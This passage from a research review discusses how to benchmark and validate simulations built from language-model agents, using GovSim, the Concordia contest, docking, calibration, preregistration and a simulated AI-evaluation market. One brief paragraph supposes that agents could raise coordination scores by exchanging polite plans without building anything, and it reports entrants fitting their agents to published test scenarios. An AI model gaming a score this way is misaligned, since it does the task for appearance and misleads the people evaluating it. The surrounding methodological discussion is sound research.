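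Yee and Koh use "baseline" for a figure that later systems can try to beat, and they describe theirs as reference points for one platform. The numbers are legitimate for that purpose, and it helps that Yee and Koh are open about the numbers' weaknesses. But they can't serve as baselines for judging emergence, because none of them estimates what the same agents would have done without one another. The single-agent threads come closest, but those agents chose different problems and were still members of the network. A fairer comparison would give the opening posts of the 164 discussions to agents working alone.

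### Should there be a single benchmark?

Hu and colleagues argue for a shared benchmark, noting that most earlier researchers had tested a few models on a task of their own, with sometimes contradictory results. They also say that large shared tests, such as the exam questions in MMLU, played a significant part in improving language models. The comparison is limited because exam questions have known right answers, and there is no such answer for whether the religion in Project Sid emerged.

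The most basic objection is that researchers want different things from a simulation. Real fishing communities have often overfished, and an accurate simulation of one that did would fail GovSim. A benchmark also has to fix details that can affect the result. Rehm put the same law, removing one agent from the group, to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be removed at once, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round. A single score for "willingness to exile" would describe only one version of the ballot. Supporters can reply that a benchmark can contain many tests, as Melting Pot does with more than 250 scenarios, and report them separately. That is reasonable, but a total score means less as the tests become more varied.

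Publishing a benchmark causes a different problem, because newer models may have seen the answers. GovSim's code and prompts are public, and the paper states that ten tons each is a sustainable catch. A newer model that takes ten tons may have worked out that figure or read it in its training data. Keeping part of the test secret, as the Concordia contest did, is one remedy. Several entrants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored much higher on the published scenarios than on the secret ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the published ones. Scores from the published scenarios alone would have made those agents look better than they were.

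A secret test becomes less secret once somebody has used it, so it eventually has to be replaced, and the replacement may be easier or harder than the original. GovSim's three settings have identical mathematics, but models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, perhaps because the fishery has only one quantity to follow. Running an unchanged agent on both the old and new versions would at least show whether the test had become harder. Inventing new games, as Barrie and Törnberg would like, does more to rule out memorisation, but a new game has no human results for comparison.

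That requires an agent that stays the same for years. Companies update and withdraw their models, so a result from a closed model may become impossible to repeat. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, and the Concordia contest used one, Gemma 2 9B, for a whole competition. But a fixed model soon falls behind newer ones. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to produce anything relevant, and a coordination failure in such a model may be weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy. A fixed model would be useful mainly for calibrating tests, with current models run alongside it.

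Cost is an obstacle, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the GovSim study with about 70 hours of computing time. They had to repair outdated software and limit themselves to one of the three settings and three runs per condition. They paid for the commercial models themselves and left out the Claude models because of the price. They still confirmed the main contrast between large and small models, and they added a new scenario in which housemates have to clear away rubbish. Most university groups could afford a small, well-maintained benchmark, though a large one that needs many runs on the newest models would mostly be limited to companies.

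People will also try to raise any score that matters, and the scores described above are fairly easy to raise without improving what they are meant to measure. Agents could score well on coordination in MultiAgentBench by exchanging polite plans, even if they built nothing. Agents trained to agree would score well in the Social Laboratory. The danger is greater for emergence, because a researcher who wants a positive result can adjust the prompts until the score is high enough. Reporting several measures makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

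These objections apply more to a single score than to common standards. Agapiou and colleagues argue for standardised reporting, so that other researchers can combine results from many studies, as medical researchers do in meta-analyses. For simulated groups, this would mean publishing the outcome of every run, the same agents' private answers, and the exact model and prompts. A sociologist and a safety tester could then use different simulations and still make the same check. However, researchers have less incentive to follow a reporting standard than to compete on a leaderboard.

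A benchmark could also score tests of emergence rather than agents. Researchers would build artificial populations with known causes, as Gotelli and Ulrich recommend for checking null models, and publish only the records. Others would then try to identify the populations in which agents had influenced one another. This would give researchers the known answers they now lack for scoring, and the benchmark would still work after models were retired or had memorised particular games. But a statistical test that works on scripted agents could fail on language-model agents, so some records would have to come from language models, with the messages between them either delivered or secretly blocked.

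## Which validation methods can be taken from social science?

People who build agent-based models faced most of these problems before language models existed. Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum (2007), in *A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics*, complained that such models were hard to compare and that the field had no standard way to analyse them. Researchers also checked them against data in very different ways, if at all. For some early models of technological change, the check was a quick comparison between a handful of runs and some very general facts. (They did allow that so much variety may be normal while a field is young.)

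Modellers in economics, ecology and operations research have developed validation methods that are still useful when the agents run on a language model, but are harder to apply. Nobody can read the rule an agent follows, the model's training data may include descriptions of the result it is supposed to reproduce, and the company that owns the model may change or withdraw it.

A hypothetical example shows how the methods fit together. The 400 members of a town's online forum are split evenly over whether to close the main street to cars, and they argue about it for a year. The forum's feed first shows each reader the posts they are likely to agree with. After a few months, only 20% of replies go to someone on the other side. A researcher rebuilds the forum with 400 language-model agents and wants to claim that the feed produced this echo chamber.

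### Describing the model and checking the program

Other researchers need a description from which they can rebuild the simulation. The ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, which ecologists introduced in 2006, is a standard outline for such descriptions. The overview covers the model's purpose, its agents and the order of events. Emergence is one of the design concepts, and here the modeller lists which results should arise from the agents' behaviour and which the rules impose. In the forum, the researcher imposes the members' opening views and the ranking of posts, and expects the separation into two camps to emerge. The details cover starting values, input data and the rules themselves.

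For a traditional model, the details would include the rule each agent follows. For a language-model agent, the researcher can give only the model's name and version, the prompts and the settings. Others can use these to call the model, but not to find out how it produces a reply. They may not get the same results either, since Wu and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same prompt to ChatGPT could produce a different spread of survey answers at different times.

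*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) distinguishes verification, which checks that the program does what the modeller intended, from validation, which checks that the results are accurate enough for the model's purpose. Two of the techniques it describes are traces, in which the modeller follows one item through the program, and tests under extreme conditions. In a simulated social network, a researcher could trace a post from its author to its readers' prompts, and check that no agent replies when all feeds are empty. These tests are worth doing because the program around a language model has ordinary bugs, like the one in SILICA's naming game.

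A trace contains the prompt and the reply, however, and doesn't show how the model got from one to the other. An agent's explanation of its reply is just more text from the same model, and Wu and colleagues object to studies that use such explanations as evidence of real social dynamics. A better way to measure how an agent chooses what to answer is to show a single agent thousands of invented feeds and record which posts it answers. Flint and colleagues did something similar for all 1,365 possible histories in their naming game. A forum has far too many possible feeds to test them all, so the researcher would learn how agents respond to a sample of them.

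### Four patterns that must appear together

Because of equifinality, a simulation that reproduces only one pattern is weak evidence. In *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) proposed that ecological models should have to reproduce several observed patterns at once. The patterns are most useful when they come from different levels of the system. For the forum, the patterns might be the following (the figures are invented).

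| Level | What the real forum's records show |
|---|---|
| Individual members | Most never change their view, but a few change it several times |
| Pairs of members | Two members who disagree stop answering each other after about three exchanges, and two who agree continue for about six |
| Reply network | 20% of replies cross between the camps, compared with about 50% if members replied at random |
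| Whole forum | After six months both camps still exist, and their average views are as far apart as at the start |

Each pattern is fairly easy to produce on its own. If agents could not change their minds, both camps would last, but nobody would ever switch sides. If agents copied whoever they talked to, some would switch, but the camps would probably merge. If a third of all wrong models passed each test and the tests were independent, only one wrong model in 81 would pass all four. Real patterns are usually related, so the tests would rule out fewer wrong models than that.

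Language-model agents would probably struggle to reproduce the last pattern. In experiments by Yang and by Chuang and colleagues, agents' opinions mostly converged unless the prompt told the agents to favour their existing beliefs. With that instruction, the simulated camps might last as long as the real ones. But their survival would no longer be evidence for the claim about the feed, because the researcher would have imposed the stubbornness that keeps the camps apart.

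Data leakage also affects the choice of patterns to validate against. People have written much more about echo chambers in general than about how many exchanges two members have before they stop talking to each other, so a match on that number is less likely to come from the model recalling its training data.

The researcher also has to decide how closely a simulation must match what it represents. Sargent advises modellers to set the acceptable range for a particular purpose, before they start building or very soon after. A model can be valid under some conditions and invalid under others, so a forum simulation that is good enough for questions about feeds may be useless for questions about moderators.

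### A rule-based model to compare with

*Docking* means testing whether two separately built models can produce the same results. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) took the name from spacecraft docking. They could find only one earlier attempt at such a test.

One of their models was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Villages sit on a square grid, and each has several cultural attributes, such as dress or religion. The main experiments used five attributes with 15 possible values each. The program repeatedly picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first village copies its neighbour's value for an attribute on which they differ. Similar villages therefore influence each other often, and villages with nothing in common never do. A run ends when every pair of neighbours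 is either identical or completely different, which can leave many distinct cultures.

The other model was Sugarscape, a much larger simulation whose agents move, eat, trade and fight. The team switched most of this off, added Axelrod's rule and counted the cultures that remained. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two models' results were identical or statistically indistinguishable. On a 20-by-20 grid, though, Axelrod's program left 16.25 cultures on average and Sugarscape left 9.23.

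The team traced the gap to a difference they had considered too small to fix. In Sugarscape every agent had one turn before any agent had a second. Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time, so some agents acted several times before others had acted at all. When the team made Sugarscape pick agents the same way, the gap disappeared. The written description of Axelrod's model was also ambiguous in several places, which the team settled in a meeting. A standard outline for describing models, such as ODD, helps to prevent such ambiguities. The work, including some further experiments, took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours between them.

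Axtell and colleagues describe three degrees of agreement between two models: identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, and the same relationships, such as a measure that falls in both models as the population grows. The third is a realistic aim for the forum. The researcher could replace Axelrod's villages with forum members, the villages' attributes with members' views on five local issues, and neighbouring villages with the people whose posts appear in a member's feed.

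Mixing reduces the number of cultures that survive in Axelrod's model. With 100 agents in fixed positions, about 20 cultures remained. When agents could move, the average fell to 1.1, and when the program paired them at random, every run ended with a single culture. If the feed causes the echo chamber as Axelrod's rule suggests, both versions of the forum should become less divided when the feed shows random posts. If the language-model agents stay in two camps even then, the division probably comes from their personas or the model prior.

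Axtell and colleagues could find the cause of their mismatch because they could change any line of either program. The forum researcher can change the order of turns or the length of the feed, but has no code to edit if the mismatch comes from inside the language model.

Docking is more helpful when a company is about to withdraw a model. While the old and new models are both available, the researcher can run the forum on each and see whether the results agree. Equivalence testing suits this comparison better than an ordinary significance test, and Axtell and colleagues suggested something like it for docking.

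### Calibrating on six months and holding back six

Calibration means choosing a model's settings so that its output agrees with data. Fagiolo and colleagues describe a three-step procedure by Werker and Brenner, which would work like this for the forum.

1. Use records to fix the settings they cover, such as how often members log in. Allow a wide range for the rest, such as how many earlier posts an agent remembers.
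2. Run the simulation with many combinations of settings and compare the output with the forum's first six months. Give each combination a weight according to how often its runs match, and drop those that never do.
3. Look for what the surviving versions have in common, with help from people who know the forum. The real forum probably has these features too, provided that the model contains no crucial false assumption.

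The researcher keeps the last six months out of this procedure and uses them as a test. Suppose the forum's managers switched in month nine to a chronological feed with equal numbers of posts from each side. The forum never recorded which posts members read, so two different explanations fit the earlier figure of 20%.

- Members read mostly their own side. Four out of five posts they read come from it, and they answer all posts equally readily, so 20% of replies cross between the camps.
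- Members scroll through everything and read both sides equally, but they are four times as likely to answer their own side. The share of replies that cross is then 1 / (1 + 4), which is also 20%.

After the switch, the share should rise to 50% under the first explanation and stay at 20% under the second. When several models agree with the available data, researchers cannot use those data to choose between them. Fagiolo and colleagues call this problem *under-determination*, and it is a consequence of equifinality. A change like the new feed is therefore a more useful test than six more months of data from the old feed.

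Suppose the real share rose to 35%, meaning that the feed explained part of the separation. If the researcher had set a margin of five percentage points, the simulated share would have to end between 30% and 40%. A result of 22% would fail, even if the simulation had matched all four patterns perfectly before the switch.

The test assumes that the language model has not seen the later months either. If the forum is public and old enough, its posts may be in the training text. Removing names may not be enough, since Wu and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes infer which events a prompt describes. A private forum, or posts written after the model's training ended, would be safer. The researcher should also compare the simulation's result with the model's direct forecast of the switch.

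Fagiolo and colleagues warn that a model with many adjustable settings can produce a wide range of outputs, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. Prompts make this problem worse, because a persona can be worded in endless ways and each wording is effectively another setting. Picking the version that fits best doesn't solve this, because all the versions may be wrong.

The forum also has only one history. Even with the same members and feed, the argument might have gone differently if someone influential had left in March. Holding back whole forums for testing would be better than holding back months, if the researcher could get the data. In *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2019) report substantial progress in validation since 2007 but want more formal tests of *ergodicity*, among other things. Ergodicity roughly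 means that starting conditions stop mattering in the long run. Small groups in naming games often don't meet this condition.

### Fixing the plan and reporting every version

In *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in a dated document before they collect data. Readers can then tell predictions from explanations made after the results were known. The forum plan would name the four patterns and their ranges, the exact model and prompts, the number of runs, and the margin for the switch in month nine. It should also name a substitute model in case the company withdraws the original before the runs finish.

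Preregistration protects less in a simulation than in an experiment with people. A researcher could run a simulated forum 50 times in private and then register the version that worked, whereas 50 experiments with human volunteers would be expensive and hard to hide. One remedy is to register predictions that nobody can test yet, such as predictions about a forum whose records are still closed or a language model that is not yet available. Another is to have an independent team check the simulation. Sargent thinks this team should work alongside the builders, because a full check of a finished simulation is expensive for what it yields.

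A registered version can still be unusual. A multiverse analysis would reveal this by running the simulation with every combination of a set of design choices. For the forum, three persona formats, two memory lengths, three language models and two ways of deciding which camp a member belongs to would make 36 versions. If the share of replies that cross between the camps rises after the switch in 34 of them, the direction of the effect does not depend much on these choices. If it rises in only 19, the main finding is that the choices matter.

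The list of reasonable choices has no natural end with language models, but a checklist such as TRAILS at least shows what a researcher left out. The 12 versions run on each model also share its prior, so the 36 versions are not independent confirmations.

### A market with 13 benchmarks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these methods to a single simulation, which covers 40 months in a market for AI models. Six companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product development. An evaluator publishes benchmark scores, and funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers react. In the main version, language models make the decisions for the companies, the funders and the regulator, and fixed rules handle the rest. In a second version, rules make all the decisions.

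The researchers wanted to know whether benchmark scores reflect customer satisfaction better when evaluators keep the benchmarks private. When all 13 benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten and widened on three.

In this simulation, a private benchmark weights abilities a little differently from its public version. Suppose the companies score 0.7 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge. If the private version moves 0.2 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, their score rises by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04, although their customers are no better off. Something like this happened on a medical benchmark that mainly tests knowledge, because the companies had put more of their research into reasoning.

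Dave and colleagues organised their checks around the four activities Sargent recommends, which concern the data, the assumptions, the program and the output. They judged the simulation by the direction and order of its effects and made no claim about their size.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Look for several patterns at once | Five appeared, of which three were design targets |
| Replace the language models with rules | The effect had the same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks |
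| Use other language models | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same order of conditions, with three runs each |
| Make benchmarks private but keep the public weights | Each gap widened in four to seven of ten runs |
| Rescore the companies' final abilities with both sets of weights | The direction was right on all 13 benchmarks |
| Add a news story to the prompts | Agents mentioned it, but their budgets changed differently in each repeat |

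The fourth check is a proper null model and provides the best evidence. In the main comparison, three gaps widened in all ten runs and the other ten gaps never widened. When the researchers changed only how scores were reported, this pattern disappeared and each gap was roughly as likely to widen as to shrink. The altered weights must therefore be responsible for the pattern.

Replacing the language models with rules resembles docking, but both versions use the same code to calculate scores, and in the rule-based runs this code accounts for 93% to 96% of the effect. So the agreement mainly suggests that this result hardly depends on who makes the companies' decisions. It does depend on the 40 months of investment, since rescoring the companies' *starting* abilities gives an effect in the wrong direction on three benchmarks. The rules and the language models gave opposite results on whether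 fees paid to evaluators concentrate the market. The language model might make a difference there, but there were only two runs with language models, and the researchers consider neither effect established.

The pattern check is weaker than what Grimm and colleagues had in mind. Two of the five patterns emerged without a rule that specified them. The market tended to concentrate around one leader, and early accidents had lasting effects, so the same company ended with anything from about 7% to 74% of the market. But Dave and colleagues did not compare these two patterns with a real market. They also had no data to hold back, because no real market has ever had only private benchmarks. Sargent thinks very high confidence in a model is usually impossible when nobody can observe the real system, and Dave and colleagues accordingly offer their results as hypotheses.

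One of their checks shows that some of the details depend on the starting set. When they added a benchmark of specialist knowledge to it, two of the three widening gaps never widened in the rule-based runs, while the third widened with every set they tried.

The study also largely avoids what Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing", in which a carefully built environment makes untested agents look more credible than they are. The researchers ran the market without language models as well, so readers can see how little the agents contributed.

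### What supporters and critics disagree about

Wu and colleagues sort the debate into three camps. Anthis and colleagues (2025), who are among the optimists, argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations could overcome the cost and practical difficulty of collecting data from people, and that problems such as bias and lack of diversity are tractable. Larooij and Törnberg, who are among the sceptics, doubt that language models make validation any easier, because an opaque model adds to the old difficulties of agent-based modelling and makes it hard to separate social phenomena from artefacts of training.

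A third group, which includes Wu and colleagues, would allow simulations within stated limits. If agents vary less than people do, Wu and colleagues would let researchers make claims about the general shape of group behaviour, but not about exact proportions or individual histories. Taillandier and colleagues set the limits according to the simulation's purpose.

- **Games and training exercises** mainly need agents that talk plausibly.
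- **Exploring ideas** is defensible if the pattern survives new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, and if some result could prove it wrong.
- **Explaining a social mechanism** requires, besides the comparison with a minimal script, a model with explicit rules in which the language model handles only limited tasks.
- **Precise forecasts**, such as election results, go beyond what current methods can support.

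The camps agree more than their labels suggest. Wu and colleagues cite Anthis and colleagues among those reporting that agents vary too little, and neither side thinks realistic conversation is enough to validate a simulation. They disagree partly about whether the faults are temporary. Better training might well produce more varied agents, and researchers can measure whether it does. It is less clear that better training would make the rule an agent follows easier to read, so Larooij and Törnberg's objection could still apply even if the problems that Anthis and colleagues hope to solve are fixed.

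They also want different things from a successful simulation. Fagiolo and colleagues describe an older version of this dispute in economics, between instrumentalists, who judge a model by its predictions, and realists, who want it to represent real-world mechanisms. Suppose the forum simulation correctly predicted the effect of a new feed in 20 forums that the language model could not have read about, and was more accurate than the rule-based version. An instrumentalist would have good reason to use it for the next forum. A realist could reply that without knowing why it works, nobody can tell when it will fail. That objection matters most when a forum's managers want to try a kind of feed that none of the 20 forums had used.
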